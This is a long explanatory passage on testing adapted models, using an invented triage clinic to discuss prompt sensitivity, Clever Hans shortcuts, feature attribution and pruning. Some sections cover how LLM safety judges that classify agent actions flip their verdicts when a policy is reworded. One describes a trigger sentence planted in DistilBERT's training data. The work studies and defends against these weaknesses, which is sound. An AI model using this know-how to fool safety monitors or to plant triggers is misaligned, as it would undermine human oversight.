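The size of the problem varies enormously between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical grading tasks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. A developer can measure this by rerunning the unchanged inputs. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the result from the flip rate after the edit and call the difference the excess flip rate:

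$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

One study tested judge models, which grade the outputs of other models. The judges were given a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and had to classify the actions as safe or unsafe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped 7–9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% also flipped when the test was rerun with the original wording. The difference, 1.1 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, only 1.1% of verdicts flipped on reruns, and rewording raised that rate by 7.6 percentage points.

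Subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose the model labels a message "urgent" in a share $p$ of runs, and labels the edited message "urgent" in a share $q$. Two runs of the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A run of the original and a run of the edited version disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The difference simplifies to

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = (q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

If the model never labels the original urgent but labels the edited version urgent 40% of the time, the excess is correctly 0.4. If the model labels the original urgent half the time, the excess is zero, even if the edit raises that share to 90%.

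Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) met this problem in *JudgeSense* when they asked judge models to rate how coherent summaries were. After a rewording of the instruction, GLM-5.2 gave the same rating 62% of the time and Gemini Flash 69%. On identical reruns, the figures were 67% and 99%. By subtraction, rewording lowered consistency by about 5 points for GLM and 30 for Gemini, although GLM was less consistent in both tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the model gives the same answer on fewer than 90% of identical reruns.

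In the clinic, the engineer reruns the 300 unchanged messages and two labels flip, so such noise is rare. The engineer then runs each of the 12 suspicious pairs ten times. Ten pairs split the same way every time. Each of the other two includes a message with a probability very close to 50%, and tiny rounding differences push it to either side, so the flips in these two pairs are not evidence that the name matters.

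### Edits that change the right answer

A nurse reads the ten remaining pairs. In one, the program replaced the patient's name, May, with June wherever the word occurred. "The pain started on 28 May" became "The pain started on 28 June", which changed the duration of the pain from several weeks to a few days. The model may have been right to change its label, so the nurse discards this pair.

Mistakes like this are fairly rare among simple edits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), people judged that 94% of the edits meant to be harmless had kept the meaning. Mistakes are probably more common among the failures, because a model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct one. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined 210 edits that turned a model's answer from right to wrong. People could still find the correct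 answer in 86% of the edited texts, so about 30 of the apparent failures were due to the edit rather than the model.

How many edits pass depends on the standard. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted an edit to an exam question if the expected answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. By that standard, 99.8% of the cases they checked were sound. Weng and colleagues were stricter. Three annotators compared each reworded policy with the original on six points, such as its scope, its exceptions and the burden of proof, and the rewording passed only if all three agreed that all six were unchanged. The stricter standard suits the clinic better, because urgency is a matter of degree and a small change in emphasis can matter.

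Changes of tone are especially hard to classify. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' cases so that they sounded more emotional or hesitant, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. Five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the tone was more emotional. Such a drop is not necessarily a plain failure, because a patient who is "sort of" short of breath may be describing a different condition from one who is short of breath.

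The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only those cases where the majority recommendation from three physicians was the same before and after the edit. No physician saw two versions of one case. Averaged over all four kinds of edit, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and MedGemma 27B lost 1.3. This filter is a good but incomplete remedy because, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent. The models are no longer current, so the method is more useful to the clinic than the scores.

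Human checkers often disagree with each other. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same three questions about 800 texts. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lower still for cases that a language model had summarised. The clinic should have two nurses judge each doubtful pair separately and a third settle disagreements.

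The nurses shouldn't know which version is the original. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) also withheld this from the two language models that checked its edits, and accepted an edit only if both approved it. Each model assessed whether the edit had changed the intended feature, made the text less fluent or altered the meaning in some other way. Recording how much text changed, as Tran did, also helps, because even a careless checker will pass nearly identical texts as equivalent.

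### Text unlike anything in training

Another of the nine remaining pairs contains a broken sentence. In replacing the patient's name, Will, with Mark, the program also turned "Will I be all right until Monday?" into "Mark I be all right until Monday?" A reader can still work out the meaning, but patients don't write like that, so the flip is poor evidence about the messages the clinic receives, and setting it aside leaves eight pairs.

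Deleting words causes more trouble than replacing them. The engineer can test whether the model uses the word "swelling" by deleting it and checking whether the label changes, but the result is often text that nobody would write. The 2021 robustness study also asked people about edits that were likely to damage a text. They judged that 39% of the edited texts still made sense and fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

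Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2018, when Feng, Wallace and colleagues published *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The few words left usually meant nothing to a human reader, but the models remained confident. A question about what Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on could be cut to the single word "did" without changing the answer.

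*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that a model's behaviour on altered inputs partly reflects how unfamiliar they are. It proposes training models on texts with missing words, so that such texts are familiar by the time the tests begin. The clinic could do this with little compute by using LoRA. It would then have to deploy the retrained model, because the results wouldn't apply to the earlier one.

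In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) extend the argument to the explanations that large language models write for their own answers. A common test of such an explanation is to delete the words it mentions and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models still predicted a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word expressing sentiment, and answered questions that lacked the necessary information. They conclude that these tests are unreliable, since a model may disregard the input and rely on knowledge from its training.

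An unchanged label is weak evidence that the model ignored the deleted words, because the label can stay the same for other reasons. A film review without "wonderful" or "dreadful" may still name the film, and the model could have learned how critics received it. A model that has to choose between "positive" and "negative" will also choose one of them when the remaining text supports neither. And a message may contain more than one sufficient reason for its label. If a patient reports a swelling tongue and trouble breathing, the message should still be labeled urgent after the engineer deletes the mention of the tongue.

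Fluent replacements avoid broken text but can introduce a different bias. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic inputs may contain hidden patterns that models exploit, such as the marks of model-written text, which some models prefer. Romanou and colleagues report a result in *Brittlebench* that would fit this warning. The most damaging type of paraphrase by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the most damaging change to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered it by 6.5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may have little effect on models, or that a language model makes questions easier by standardising the language when it rewrites them.

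If the clinic has a language model reword its messages, it may get a similarly overly favorable result. To avoid this, the clinic could borrow phrases from other patients' messages. It could also follow *Decodability Is Not Validity*, in which a language model proposed replacement phrases and an ordinary program inserted them, leaving the rest of each text unchanged.

### Several changes in one edit

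In five of the eight remaining pairs, the program had replaced a name like Doris with a name like Kayla, and the label changed from urgent to not urgent. Most women called Doris are old, and most women called Kayla are not. The engineer had kept the patient's apparent sex the same but changed their apparent age, which is medically relevant. When the engineer repeated the five edits using names from the same generation as the originals, four of the labels no longer changed. The model was probably guessing the patient's age from the name, which is a bad method when the clinic has the date of birth on file.

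Published tests have similar ambiguities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two grading prompts it described as semantically equivalent. The preferred answer changed on two of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. However, the second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the wording or the instructions caused the changes.

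The usual remedy is to make each change separately and then make them together. Suppose the engineer rewrites 300 messages in a casual style, replacing "Dear Dr Patel" with "Hi" and adding "Sent from my phone" at the end. The two changes together flip 34 labels. Separate runs give this picture:

| | Greeting unchanged | Greeting changed to "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| No phone line | 0 flips | 0 flips |
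| Phone line added | 21 flips | 34 flips |

The greeting flips no labels by itself, but it seems to account for 13 flips when the phone line is also present. This could happen if the effects of the two changes on the log-odds simply add up. For example, the model might rate a message 70% likely to be urgent. The new greeting alone lowers that to 60%, and the phone line alone lowers it to 55%, so neither change crosses the 50% threshold. Together, they lower the probability to 44%. The engineer could have found the greeting's separate effect by comparing probabilities instead of labels.

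Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions altered by pairs of edits. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit did alone. Making the same two edits in reverse order could give a quite different result.

It is still unclear whether the phone line matters because it mentions a phone or because it adds a line to the end of the message. *Decodability Is Not Validity* addresses this kind of question with placebo edits, which change the text but leave the feature being tested alone. The engineer could add "Thank you for your time" to the same 300 messages. If this also flips about 20 labels, the mention of a phone is not the cause. The placebo should be about as large as the real edit, because a smaller one will make the real edit look more important than it is. In one of that study's datasets, the placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites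 they were meant to check.

### Conditions nobody tried

Testing combinations soon becomes impossible. If the nurses list 20 features that a message can have or lack, such as a formal greeting, a typo or a mention of pregnancy, there are

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140 \text{ triples}, \qquad 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ combinations}$$

Trying every combination of the 20 features on 300 messages would take about 315 million runs. Software engineers often test every pair of features instead. Eight well-chosen patterns of the 20 features cover all four cases for each pair (both present, both absent, or either one alone). Running these patterns on 300 messages takes 2,400 runs, but could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular features are present together.

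The list is a more serious limit, because nobody will test a feature that isn't on it. Held-out messages don't reliably cover the missing features. If a condition occurs in one message in 1,000, the chance that a random set of 1,000 messages contains no example is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 200 messages a day, the clinic would receive such a message about every five days.

The clinic also cannot rely on a list of another model's weaknesses. For every pair of models that Weng and colleagues compared, both models flipped on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. The results also depended on which text the researchers reworded. Among the four smaller models in the study, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate with one safety policy and the largest with another.

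Whenever a nurse overrules the model on a real message, the clinic's engineer can look for what was unusual about the message and add that feature to the test suite. People who didn't build the model should also write some of the tests, since they are likely to think of different features.

### The dispute over scoring

The clinic's adapted model picks one of two labels, so a flip is easy to recognise. Many other models answer in free text, so a program has to extract the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this extraction accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier researchers found.

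In one study, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. The usual scoring program compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an exact match. With this program, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, where the usual program could already recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy was stable by either method.

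Some later work supports them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from American law school admission tests. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between no added prompt, an expert persona and a fixed answer format. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the sensitivity to prompts that state neither the task nor the allowed labels. Across ten such prompts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69% accuracy on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Across ten prompts with clear instructions, it averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Clear instructions are only a partial solution, though, because they lowered the accuracy of two other Llama models on the same reviews.

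Bellibatlu and colleagues reply to Hua and colleagues that judge models are themselves sensitive to wording. They reworded the instructions given to 25 judge models on four tasks. After they subtracted the models' own noise, the average drop in agreement ranged from 3 points for choosing the more relevant passage to 18 points for rating summaries. When they also accounted for similarities between models from the same company, the drop was clearly above their 2-point threshold on two of the four tasks.

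*Brittlebench* is a weaker objection than it first appears. The losses it reports, 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, come from the worst of several word-level edits on each benchmark. Each test ran only once, so the losses include some noise. The edits also damaged the questions themselves, while Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around them, and a model could easily be robust to one kind of change but not the other.

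*Flaw or Artifact?* also contains the most important evidence for a clinic. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some versions and wrong with others. The figure was 48% for graduate-level science questions. As in the name test, average accuracy can hide such changes. Hua and colleagues are probably right that much of the reported instability in benchmark scores comes from poor scoring, but a change in the instructions could still cause a patient's message to get the wrong label.

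Developers need a rule for scoring replies that a program can't read. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often returned badly formatted verdicts. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% when they excluded those verdicts and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip. Developers should choose the rule before seeing the results and report how many replies it affected.

Scoring also affects the clinic's comparison with its base model. Fine-tuning taught the adapted model to answer with one of the two labels, but the base model, given a plain prompt, might assign 0.3% to "urgent", 0.2% to "not urgent" and the rest to other words. Its label would then depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and almost any edit could flip it. The engineer should therefore check that the base model puts most of its probability on the two labels before taking the nine of the original 12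 name flips that also occurred in it as evidence that the adapted model inherited the problem. If it doesn't, the engineer can name the labels in the prompt and add a few solved examples. These changes removed most of this kind of variation in experiments by Pecher and colleagues.

### What is left of the 12 flips

Eight of the 12 flips remain after the reruns and the nurse's reading. They are 2.7% of the 300 messages, with a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 5.2%. At 200 messages a day, about five patients a day would get a different label if they had a different name. The cause is only partly clear, since four of the eight flips seem to come from apparent age. But the fault is well established, because even one such pair would prove that it exists, however many other messages pass.

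A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If all 300 labels had stayed the same, the clinic could say that name changes of this kind rarely matter in messages like these, but it would have learned almost nothing about Spanish messages, names from other countries, or a new name combined with a phone line.

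## Why adaptation makes explanations more important

The invented clinic's engineer found that adding "Sent from my phone" to messages changes the model's labels, but someone first had to think of trying that line. Nobody can list every feature that a model might use. To explain a label, the engineer instead starts with a message as the patient wrote it and looks for the parts that produced the label. The most common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each word or pixel a score for its contribution. Explanations are useful for any model, but arguably developers need them more when someone else did the pre-training.

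### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is also called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how a commission of experts apparently confirmed the horse's ability before Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answers. Hans failed, because he had been responding to small cues in the questioner's posture. More questions from people who knew the answers would not have revealed this.

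The same paper gives a well-known counterpart from machine learning, which researchers described in 2019. An image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag, and its accuracy did not reveal that it relied on the tag.

Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation between a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ of the input by the condition

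$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

If 10% of the clinic's messages are urgent but 25% of those with the phone line are, the phone line meets this condition. "My tongue is swelling up" also meets it, but no nurse would call that spurious. Anders, Weber and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020) that whether a feature is a shortcut often depends on expert knowledge. A nurse can apply that knowledge only after learning which features the model uses, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

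Anders and colleagues also distinguish shortcuts from backdoors, whose planted signals override the genuine evidence in the input. A shortcut occurs naturally in the data, nearly always alongside genuine evidence for the same label, so its influence is weaker and harder to detect.

### The argument in four steps

1. The developer did not choose the base model's training data and usually cannot inspect it.
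2. The developer's own dataset is small, so it may contain few or no cases in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.
3. The held-out data usually comes from the same source, so it has the same gap.
4. A flaw in one base model can affect every model that developers adapt from it.

If all this is true, a good score on held-out data is weaker evidence of an adapted model's reliability than it seems, and evidence about what the model bases its predictions on adds information that the score doesn't provide.

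Anders and colleagues suggest looking for a dataset's flaws by examining a model trained on it. A developer who doesn't have the pre-training data has hardly any other way to find them.

The design of an experiment in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows how badly a small dataset can mislead. Each image dataset had 1,000 examples, split evenly between two classes. A misleading feature, such as a watermark, appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. With 800 images for training and 200 for validation, this works out to only two validation images with the feature in the class that normally lacks it, and two without it in the class that normally has it.

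A model that used only the watermark would get 196 of the 200 validation images right, or 98%. A model that ignored the watermark and was right 95% of the time would score lower, so a developer who picked the model with the higher score would pick the one that relied on the watermark. If all four combinations of class and watermark were equally common in use, that model would be right only half the time.

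Delzer and Bender's models started from random weights, so small datasets cause this problem with or without pre-training. But pre-training makes small datasets attractive, because few people would expect to train a language model from scratch on several thousand patient messages.

### Nine film reviews

*Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022) is an early example of what explanations can add when data is scarce. Chen, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on small samples of film reviews and used feature attribution to find the ten most important words in each of 1,000 test reviews. They then identified which words were associated with each predicted label.

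Before fine-tuning, BERT called nearly every review positive and was right 49.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on nine reviews raised its accuracy to 60.3%. Accuracy on reviews from a different website, Yelp, rose from 49.9% to 61.6%, so testing on a second source would also have suggested that the model was learning the task. But at that stage, the words most associated with negative predictions were common words unrelated to the task. Words such as "bad" and "good" became important only with about ten times as many training reviews, when accuracy reached 84.7%.

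Nobody would deploy a model that is 60% accurate, so in this case the score was enough to warn people against using it. The clinic also has far more than nine messages. The study is still useful because it shows that accuracy can rise on two sources at once for reasons that have little to do with the task.

### The X-ray study

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced a fault in an adapted model to its base model. (The figures below come from the preprint. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.) To imitate a hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few X-rays of infected patients, they combined images from two sources. They took 2,597 chest X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, all negative because they predated the pandemic. They added 342 positive and 193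 negative images, gathered from many places, from a public collection on GitHub.

Because they had so few positive images, Kauffmann and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from a frozen pre-trained model, PubMedCLIP, rather than training a large network from scratch. PubMedCLIP is a version of the image model CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images, and the false positive rate is the share of negative images that the classifier labeled positive. The results below are for the 140 test images.

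| Test images | Positive | Negative | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| From GitHub | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| From the NIH | 0 | 45 | 100% (negatives only) | 0% |

The classifier was right about every NIH image but wrong about 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images, which were more like the mixture a hospital would see in practice. This 40% error rate is imprecise because the sample is small (Wilson interval 23% to 59%).

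About 36% of the negative test images came from GitHub, but only 6% of the negative training images did. If the test set had had the same mix as the training set, the same classifier would have scored better overall, with a false positive rate of about 2.5% and a balanced accuracy of about 94%.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP without the classifier. The model turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists:

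$$k(x, x') = \Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$$

A method called BiLRP divides the similarity score for two images among pairs of regions, one from each image, to show which regions make the images similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images, although the lungs should have mattered most. This analysis didn't require a classifier or knowledge of where each image came from.

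They then explained the classifier's decisions. For "negative" predictions, it relied largely on marks in the upper right corner, which were much alike across the NIH images. Since nearly all the negative training images came from the NIH, the classifier had learned to associate those marks with health. Negative images from GitHub had different marks, so the classifier often classified them as positive.

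### The same flaw in other tasks

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the original CLIP and three other pre-trained image models. They trained two new output layers on each model's features, one to distinguish eight kinds of truck and the other to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. The explanations suggested that CLIP relied on a logo that appears in some photographs of garbage trucks, so the researchers inserted a similar logo into every test image. For fish, they selected the photographs that also showed people and reweighted them so that a person's presence no longer helped to predict the species.

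| Base model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish photographed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained on labelled images | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

With the logo, 55% of the CLIP classifier's errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. CLIP was the best base for trucks on the original images but not on the images with logos. Barlow Twins did not respond to the logo at all but did much worse on fish when people were in the picture.

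These differences probably come from the training methods. CLIP learns to match images with accompanying text, and writing in an image is often a good clue to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is enough to do that. A clinic therefore can't assume that two base models with similar scores rely on similar shortcuts.

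PubMedCLIP and CLIP both relied on text. PubMedCLIP may have inherited this reliance from CLIP or learned it again from its own captions. Either way, developers who build on these models for unrelated tasks could all run into the same problem, and each would see it only in their own task.

For this reason, Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the base model. They removed ten feature maps (grids of activations) from an early layer of CLIP, choosing those that responded most to text. The truck classifier then scored 85.0% with or without the logo. Removing 20 feature maps lowered both scores to 81.2%. A repair to one adapted model helps only that model, but repairing the base model saves later developers from having to fix this problem themselves.

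### Could other checks have found the fault?

Breaking down the results by source exposed the X-ray fault before any explanation did. Developers who have source labels should start with this breakdown, because counting errors is easier than interpreting explanations. The clinic should therefore store the date, web form and practice with each message. But many datasets lack such labels, and a breakdown can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in every source.

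A breakdown also doesn't show what caused the errors. The errors on GitHub images could have come from different machines or from patients with other lung diseases. Kauffmann and colleagues needed the explanations to suspect the annotations.

Altering the images is another option. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment on models pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of them performed just as well with the lungs covered. The experimenters only had to know where the relevant evidence should be, not which shortcut the models used. The result shows that something is wrong, but finding out what the models used instead takes more work.

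Explanations can partly replace missing source labels. SpRAy groups a model's explanations so that images the model classifies for similar reasons end up together. A person can then inspect the groups and find any in which the model relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled when the shortcut was complex or when very few examples lacked it, which are the cases where developers most need help.

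In their overall comparison, repair methods that use explanations generally outperformed those that don't. The most consistent one generates altered copies of images that change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) also reports using explanation-based methods to find and reduce shortcuts on four medical datasets.

### Highlighted features the model may not use

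A more serious doubt concerns the explanations themselves. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it did not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

Only the networks from the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If feature attribution shows what a model has learned, it should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

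Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including the one that had revealed the copyright tag on the horses. When a test image had the watermark, the pixels there received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance. Among the networks that had seen watermarks, whether the watermark had been a useful clue explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly pick out bright or sharply outlined parts of an image.

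Printed text on an X-ray is also bright and sharply outlined, so the same doubt applies to the work of Kauffmann and colleagues. Their truck experiment is the least affected. BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but the truck itself for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and a method that responded only to bright areas would have given similar results for all three. Inserting the logo then confirmed that it changed CLIP's answers. The X-ray explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the evidence for it is weaker because nobody erased the annotations and ran the classifier again.

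It is unclear how far this result applies to text. The clinic should treat a highlighted word as a possible reason for the label and test this by changing the word to see whether the label changes.

### Are foundation models too large to explain?

Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, argue that better techniques will not solve the problem, because three barriers lie in the models themselves:

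- Scale. Most explanation methods describe a system with billions or trillions of parameters by means of something far simpler, which cannot be faithful to all of it. Using a larger model to explain a smaller one only creates a larger model that needs explaining.
- Non-linearity. A slight change in wording can change the answer, so one fixed explanation of one answer may give a coherent account of something accidental.
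- Untraceable data. Training examples influence a model jointly and in an order that matters, so nobody can trace a behaviour back to particular examples, or easily check that an explanation reflects a real mechanism.

They would base trust on extensive testing, attacks on the model, measures of uncertainty and open reporting of known failures.

This position paper has no experiments, and it concerns full explanations of how a model works. The clinic has a much narrower question, whether the phone line affects a label, and answering it doesn't require understanding 8 billion parameters. Kauffmann and colleagues found and removed a shortcut in CLIP without explaining the rest of the model, although CLIP is small by current standards.

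The point about non-linearity does apply to the clinic. If rewording a message changes which words appear to matter, a nurse shouldn't read much into a single explanation and should look for features that recur across many messages. If developers can't work out what a base model learned from its data, explanations are harder to verify, but a good test score is also harder to interpret. Testing alone would still leave the clinic unprotected against a shortcut that its test messages never expose.

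### A shortcut that the developer's data never shows

Explanations have much the same weakness. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a developer who receives a model that recognises horses partly by a copyright tag. None of the developer's own photographs have tags. The model labels them correctly and every explanation highlights the horse, so the developer approves the model. In use, it labels a tagged photograph of a cat as a horse.

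Nothing went wrong with the explanations, since an explanation can only highlight features that are present in the input. This is a serious problem for the four-step argument, which relied on the developer's data having gaps, because explanations of messages from that data have the same gaps. They can expose a shortcut that is present but happens to give the right answers, like the marks on the NIH images, but not one that is missing from the data.

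Linhardt and colleagues respond by weakening whatever the developer has not been able to check. Take a weight $w_{\text{old}}$ that carries an activation $a$ to the next layer. In a simplified form, their method looks for a new weight $w$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w - w_{\text{old}})^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is the average of the squared activation over the data whose explanations the developer has approved. The first term keeps the explanations of that data as they were. The second makes the model less sensitive to the activation in general, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

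$$w = c\,w_{\text{old}}, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}$$

The developer can get the same effect without retraining by multiplying the activation by $c$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$. An activation that responds to horses might have $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 4$, so $c = 4/5 = 0.8$ and most of the activation remains. An activation that responds to copyright tags is close to zero on the developer's photographs. If its $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is 0.01, then $c = 0.01/1.01$, or about 0.01, and the model almost stops responding to the tags, even if the developer didn't know they existed.

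In practice, one activation may respond to both horses and tags. A second version of the method therefore scales combinations of activations that tend to vary together, and it generally worked better.

### What the remedy achieved and what it cost

Linhardt and colleagues tried the second version on a small language model, DistilBERT. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive film reviews in its training data, then pruned the model using 2,000 reviews. On unaltered test reviews, pruning lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.1%. When every test review ended with the planted sentence, accuracy was 50% before pruning and 88.8% afterwards.

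The shortcut seems to have depended on what the model had learned in pre-training. DistilBERT splits "unrefined" into pieces, including "fine", a word of praise. When the researchers left out "unrefined", the model did not learn the shortcut.

In a set of skin lesion photographs, some images of harmless moles contained coloured patches. Further training on 700 patch-free images per class improved accuracy on patch-free images but left the model just as vulnerable to patches. This fits Salman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning tends to leave a feature unchanged if it never occurs in the new data. Pruning raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 points but did not completely remove the patches' effect.

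The results were mixed. In a task with mountain bikes, where the shortcut was weak, neither pruning nor any other method improved accuracy on images that contained the shortcut. Pruning helped a model that detected blond hair to find blond men, whom it had often missed. But the pruned model found fewer blond people in hats or in blurry photographs, where the hair is hard to see and weaker clues had been useful.

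Choosing how strongly to prune is also hard, because a developer with no examples of the shortcut can't measure whether pruning has removed it. Linhardt and colleagues used the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on the approved data by no more than 5%, and they recommend setting this limit between 1% and 5%.

A 2.3-point drop in accuracy would mean 23 more errors in 1,000 messages. The greater concern for the clinic is that the method treats a symptom missing from the training data the same way as a missing shortcut. Pruning on the clinic's training messages would weaken features that respond to copyright tags or their equivalent. But none of those messages is about a child under one, so pruning might also weaken what the base model has learned about fever in newborns.

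*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) looks for shortcuts in the model's weights, so it needs no examples in which a shortcut fails. It reports that the shortcuts it found persisted through full fine-tuning. The clinic could use this method to find candidate shortcuts for altered-input tests without the risks of pruning.

The clinic could also use a pruned copy only as an alarm. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring the differences between the original and pruned models during use. The clinic would keep sorting messages with the original model, run the copy alongside it, and send a nurse every message on which the two disagree. The label on those messages probably depends on something that was rare or absent in the data the clinic had checked, which could be a shortcut or a real sign that a baby is sick.

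## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true of the model

Clark and colleagues found that explanations gave a watermark extra importance even in networks that had never learned to use it. The invented clinic therefore has to check an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model used. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. If the clinic's model relies on the line "Sent from my phone", a faithful explanation of its labels will cite that line and look absurd to a nurse.

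These are four common methods of feature attribution:

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One message, divided into parts | The model's score with each part removed in turn | The drop in score for each part | Output probabilities |
| LIME | One message and many random partial copies | A simple weighted sum that imitates the model near this message | One weight per part | Output probabilities (labels alone give a coarser result) |
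| Shapley values | One message and all combinations of its parts, or a sample of them | The average change when a part joins the others | Shares that add up to the change in score | Output probabilities |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | One message and the network's weights and activations | The output score, passed back layer by layer | One share per token | Full weights |

### One message, several explanations

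Suppose a patient reports mild chest pain, and the adapted model rates the message 60% likely to be urgent. The engineer removes "chest pain", "mild" or both and runs the model again. These are the (invented) urgency scores:

| | Without "mild" | With "mild" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "chest pain" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| With "chest pain" | 0.80 | 0.60 |

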